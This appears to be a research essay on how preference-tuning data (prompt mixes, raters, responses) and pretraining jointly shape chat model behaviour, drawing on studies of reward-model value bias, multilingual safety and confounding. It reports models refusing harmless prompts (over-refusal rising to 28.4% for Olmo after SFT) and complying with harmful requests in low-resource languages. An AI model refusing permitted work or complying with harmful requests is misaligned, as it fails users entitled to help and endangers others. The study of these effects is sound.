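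*Unpacking DPO and PPO* does include a safety score. Adding math and coding prompts changed it by less than a point for both Tülu 2 and Llama 3, but you wouldn't expect such prompts to affect refusals much. Running DPO on arena votes from 2024 cut Tülu 2's score from 91.8 to 58.1, but this changed the responses and raters as well as the prompts. A more useful test would keep the reward model fixed and vary the share of unsafe or role-play prompts.

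Tone is harder to score. Ettinger and colleagues relied partly on "vibe tests", reading a model's answers to see whether they liked them. They chose a model with shorter answers even though it scored lower on some benchmarks, and they admit they don't love the style that does well on AlpacaEval. A developer who picks a prompt mix by its AlpacaEval score may end up with more of that style.

An average score can also hide that a model serves some users poorly. The Olmo 3 benchmarks are in English, so a mix that made the model worse in Spanish could still score highest. Aya, a multilingual collection, supplies 2.5% of the final DPO prompts, and the mixing table wouldn't show whether removing it made the model worse for people who write in languages other than English.

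## How can prompt effects be told apart from pretraining and rater effects?

To measure the effect of prompts, researchers have to change the prompts and keep the base model, the raters and the source of the responses the same. Few experiments do all of this. Experiments that change the other factors show that base models and raters matter too, and that the same data can affect one model much more than another.

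### One symptom, four possible causes

Suppose a chat model writes poor Swahili and uses bullet points where people want prose. Each fault has at least four possible causes:

| Source | Poor Swahili | Too many bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base model saw little Swahili text | The base model saw many web pages full of lists |
| Prompts | The pool has few Swahili prompts | Most prompts in the pool suit a list |
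| Raters | The raters barely read Swahili and pick almost at random | The raters like lists, whatever the prompt |
| Responses | Both responses to each Swahili prompt are bad | The more accurate response usually happens to have the bullets |

The causes need different remedies. For example, adding Swahili prompts won't help much if the raters can't read Swahili. But someone who sees only the finished model can't tell the causes apart, so outside researchers couldn't explain why GPT-5.2 refused some English prompts but none of the Swahili versions.

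Movva and colleagues write the probability of a particular comparison appearing in a dataset as a product:

$$\Pr(x)\cdot\Pr(y_A,y_B\mid x)\cdot\Pr(\ell\mid y_A,y_B,x)$$

Here $\Pr(x)$ is the prompt mix. The middle term describes which responses $y_A$ and $y_B$ the raters see for that prompt, and the last term describes their vote $\ell$. Pretraining isn't in the formula because it happens before anyone collects the data, but it determines the starting point of both the reward model and the chat model.

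The responses that people compare can also affect what a reward model learns. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction for starting a conversation about their values. PRISM then showed them responses drawn from 21 models, which differed mostly in tone, style and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with different values, so these differed more in content. A reward model could learn a lot about refusals from PRISM but little from Community Alignment, even if the same people had asked the same questions in both.

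A prompt effect can also look like a rater's opinion. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability, even in a good answer to a question about low-carbon travel.

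### Reward models keep some of their base model's values

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it may keep some of that model's preferences. An early sign came from two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one based on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

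Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst, and compared how each model ranked words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "skills") and with communion (such as "friends" and "relationships").

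When the question was about the greatest thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so it is unlikely that either family ranks certain words higher regardless of the question.

The same difference appeared in how likely the underlying language models were to produce these words, both in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and in the base models. Christian and colleagues also compared the chat versions with a method based on the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Rearranging that solution gives

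$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The formula gives the reward that would turn model $\pi_1$ into model $\pi_2$, even if nobody ever trained one from the other. The researchers gave more weight to likely words, because a ratio between two tiny probabilities can be huge without affecting what anyone sees.

With Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$, "Freedom" had the highest reward of more than 85,000 candidates and "Love" the second lowest. The lowest was the marker that starts bold text, so Gemma was much more likely than Llama to open its answer in bold. Because these were chat versions, the difference may have come from tuning. Still, the difference shows that two models can format answers differently before anyone trains a reward model from them.

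Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two chat versions, using identical settings and the same 77,000 comparisons. The gap in values narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped closing. With another dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and found that it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove the gap. Even then, a reward model based on Qwen differed from both of the others. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's training method deliberately preserves more of the original model.

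The gap was similar with either dataset. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and raters, so for this trait the base model seems to matter more than an ordinary change of preference data. But the test asked for one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world, and few preference prompts resemble that. A base model's preferences probably last longest on subjects that the prompt pool hardly covers. Preference data may override the base model's formatting habits sooner, because formatting varies in a large share of comparisons.

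### When the base model barely knows a language

A model's behavior can be skewed even when its prompt pool is balanced. Shen, Tan and colleagues (*The Language Barrier*, 2024) translated Anthropic's HH-RLHF data so that every language had the same examples. They then trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on this data in five languages with plenty of training text, including English and Spanish, and five with little, including Hausa and Urdu. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests, excluding irrelevant answers.

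| Training | Languages with plenty of text | Languages with little text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| SFT | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| SFT, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% |

The gap between well-resourced languages and the others grew from 3 points before training to 13 after SFT. An English-heavy prompt pool did not cause this, though someone who saw only the trained model might think it did. The reward model also did worse in the less-resourced languages, where it picked the better response 49.4% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 63.3% in the well-resourced ones. RLHF with this reward model reversed some of the gains from SFT.

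Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is pretraining. To test this, they repeated the SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. Harmful answers fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in the languages with little text and from 57.4% to 55.0% in the others, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points. The extra pretraining may have been too small to close the gap, but this result doesn't show that pretraining caused it.

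Translation could also have contributed. One small translation model produced the training data and the test prompts, and it translated the answers back into English for grading. If it was worse at Hausa than at Spanish, the Hausa data had worse prompts and responses, even with the same number of each. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a study in which naively translated training data reduced performance.

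In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built safety data in 44 languages. They replaced the dangerous words in each prompt with blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms. Models trained on this data became safer in other languages by nearly as much as in those 44. Weak pretraining in a language may therefore limit safety training less than it did for Llama 2. But developers had already tuned most of these models, which could have made the new safety training transfer more easily.

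### Who asks about what?

Chat logs seldom contain much information about who wrote a prompt. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes 8,011 conversations, each linked to a survey that the participant filled in beforehand. The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. For each conversation, they chose whether to talk about anything they liked, their values, or something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer with a slider.

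The researchers sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and estimated how well a person's gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion predicted which topics they raised. Of the coefficients, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Older people brought up elections and travel more often than younger people did. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region did.

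So the makeup of a group affects its prompt mix, which the surveys of OpenAI's contractors and Anthropic's crowdworkers couldn't show. The effect seems modest, though, because every topic had authors from many backgrounds, and the type of conversation strongly influenced the topic. A developer who wants a different prompt mix may get further by changing the instructions than by recruiting different people.

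Model rankings changed with both the subject and the participants. Zephyr-7B did well in controversial conversations but not in open-ended ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Compared with their overall rankings, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa.

PRISM warns that people in different groups may ask about different things, so the regional shifts may reflect differences in topic rather than taste. For example, if men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly, men will seem to dislike GPT-4. PRISM used a subset with equal numbers of each type of conversation, which reduces this problem but doesn't equalize the topics within each type. Chance could also cause some of the shifts, since the top ten models changed places a lot between random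 samples of 100 people.

The same ambiguity affects a simulation in which 100 people picked one model for everybody. When all 100 were men, the choice tended to suit other participants less well than when the 100 were a representative sample. The men's ratings depended on what they had asked as well as on what they liked, so the simulation measures prompt and rater effects together.

### When the person who asks also judges

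*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic classifier to measure how toxic (rude or disrespectful) the prompts and responses in PRISM were. People gave toxic responses lower ratings on average, but those who wrote more toxic prompts rated them higher. Toxic prompts also drew more toxic responses. Adding such prompts to a pool therefore tends to add both toxic responses and raters who are more tolerant of them.

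The result may arise because some people like rudeness whatever the subject, or because anyone who asks for an insult wants a rude answer. Comparing each person's ratings on their own rude and polite prompts would help separate the two explanations. PRISM asked each person for six conversations, so the comparison is possible in principle, although very toxic prompts are rare in the data.

It also matters whether the data records raters' scores or only the winning response. Toxic responses scored lower on average, but in controversial conversations, a more toxic response was more likely to be the highest rated of its group. A reward model trained only on the winners could therefore learn to favor toxicity even though raters generally scored it lower.

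Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call the general problem confounding, where some characteristic of the user affects both the prompt and the judgment. Their example is medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also prefer detailed, technical answers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts prefer the more detailed answer 80% of the time and other people prefer it 30% of the time, whatever the question. Suppose also that experts write 90% of the technical questions and 10% of the everyday ones.

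| Questions | Written by experts | Detailed answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 90% | 75% |
| Everyday | 10% | 35% |

In this example, no one's preference for detail depends on the question, even though technical questions seem to call for it. The reward model predicts well as long as experts keep asking most of the technical questions. But when a patient pastes in a technical question about a diagnosis, the model predicts that the detailed answer will be preferred 75% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

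Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose assigning prompts to raters at random. If experts and other people each judge half of both kinds of question, the detailed answer wins 55% of the time on both, and the false difference disappears. The drawback is that raters have to judge strangers' prompts. The 55% rate also matches neither group's preferences, so a developer who wants to serve both still has to know who is asking.

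### Experiments that separate the causes

| What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mix | Base model and reward model or raters | Effect of the prompts |
| Raters | Prompts and responses | Effect of the raters |
| Weights on existing comparisons | The comparisons themselves | Effect of a different balance of prompts or raters |
| Base model | Preference data and settings | Effect of pretraining and anything else that differs between the base models |
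| Stage of training | The test | When a behavior appears |

The RLHF experiment with Aya changed only the prompts, while the Olmo 3 runs changed the responses too.

Researchers can change only the raters by having several groups judge the same comparisons, as in MultiPref. Findeis and colleagues score how strongly raters favor a trait by combining how often the responses differ in it with how well it predicts the winner. For structured formatting, the two sets of experts scored 0.22 and 0.23, the two sets of non-experts 0.25 and 0.26, and GPT-4 Turbo 0.29. Sets of the same type of rater differed by only 0.01, so the differences between types are probably real. Arena voters scored 0.17, but they also judged different prompts and responses.

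Individual raters can disagree more than these averages suggest. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs. In PRISM, seven religious and seven non-religious participants used nearly identical prompts to ask whether God exists, but they still preferred different answers.

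Reweighting is cheaper because it uses comparisons the developer already has. In the medical example, weighting each expert's comparison by 0.56 and everyone else's by 5 would make the two groups count equally on technical questions. The win rate for detailed answers would then fall from 75% to the correct average of 55%. But a few comparisons would carry much of the total weight, so 1,000 of them would be only about as informative as 360 unweighted ones.

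Reweighting also requires that every kind of user has some chance of appearing with every kind of prompt, a condition Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call overlap. If only experts had asked technical questions, reweighting couldn't show what other people wanted. The developer also has to know which users are experts, and most chat logs don't include that.

Testing a model before and after tuning shows when a behavior appeared. Ryan and colleagues did this with 245 survey questions about global issues that people in seven countries had answered. After tuning, the models' answers moved closer to American opinions relative to those in China, Jordan and Nigeria. So pretraining can't explain the full difference in the finished models, but the comparison can't show which part of tuning caused the shift.

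### Testing two base models with two prompt mixes

A researcher who wants to separate prompts from pretraining can train two base models on each of two prompt mixes. In this invented example, the figures are how often the four finished models refuse harmless requests:

| | Mix 1 | Mix 2 | Effect of switching to mix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
| Base B | 18% | 26% | +8 points |
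| B compared with A | +6 points | +6 points | |

Switching to mix 2 adds 8 points whichever base model you use, and using base B adds 6 points whichever mix you use. The interaction is the difference between the two prompt effects:

$$(26-18)-(20-12)=0$$

With no interaction, the effects simply add up, so you can get from 12% to 26% by adding 8 and 6.

If the researcher had trained only two models, base A on mix 1 and base B on mix 2, the refusal rates would have been 12% and 26%, and the researcher could not have told how much of the 14-point gap came from the prompts and how much from the base models. Comparisons between two companies' released models have the same problem, and the raters and responses usually differ as well.

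Next, change one cell, so that base B refuses only 10% of harmless requests after training on mix 2:

| | Mix 1 | Mix 2 | Effect of switching to mix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
| Base B | 18% | 10% | −8 points |
| B compared with A | +6 points | −10 points | |

The interaction is now −16 points. Switching the mix changed both models' refusal rates by 8 points, but in opposite directions, so the average effect of the mix is zero, which wrongly suggests that prompts don't matter. The average difference between the base models, −2 points, is also misleading, because whether A or B refuses more depends on the mix.

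An interaction is harder to measure than either prompt effect because it combines the errors of all four cells. With 1,000 test requests per cell, the standard error is under 2 points for each prompt effect and about 2.5 for the interaction. An interaction of 16 points would be clear, but one of 3 points could easily be chance. Results also vary between training runs, so the researcher should train each combination more than once.

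Whether the prompt mix and the base model appear to interact also depends on the scale. In the first table, the prompt effects are equal in percentage points, but mix 2 multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.83 for base A and by 1.60 for base B. A fixed bonus in the reward should multiply both models' odds by the same factor, so two models that learned the same preference could show a small interaction in percentage points only because they started at different refusal rates.

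Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a version of this design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own instruction data and on each other's, three times per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

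This is good evidence that pretraining can outweigh tuning data, but the experiment used SFT and changed the example responses along with the prompts. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so "pretraining" here includes more than the text they were trained on. Instruction data doesn't usually target cognitive biases. I expect tuning to have more influence on formatting or refusals, which it often does target.

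For refusals, Neuwinger and colleagues provide a real interaction. They applied the same multilingual safety data to several chat models and measured how often the models refused harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones:

| Model | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
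| Olmo-3-7B | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

SFT raised over-refusal by 7 points on average, with a 26-point rise for Olmo and a 10-point fall for the newer Apertus. The odds of refusal also rose about fourteenfold for Olmo and fell by half for the newer Apertus, so the choice of scale can't explain the difference.

But three of the four models had refusal rates between 13.4% and 14.1% after SFT, despite very different starting rates. The base version of Apertus-8B, trained on the same data, ended up at 13.5%. For these models, the data largely determined the final refusal rate, and the size of the change mostly reflected each model's starting rate. The starting model therefore seems to matter a great deal when we compare the changes, but hardly at all, apart from Olmo, when we compare the final rates.

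The agreement was weaker on the team's other set of harmless prompts, where Llama ended up at 6.8% after SFT and the Apertus models at 13 to 14%. Some of the refusals may also have been reasonable, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Pretraining may not explain why Olmo responded so differently, since different developers had tuned the models.

The effect of training data can also depend on language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated the same harmless training data into nine languages and fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on it. The effect on safety depended on the combination of model, training language and test language, and in some combinations the models complied with harmful requests four times as often as before. A developer who tests a new prompt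 mix on one model in English therefore can't assume it will have the same effect on another model, or on the same model in Swahili.
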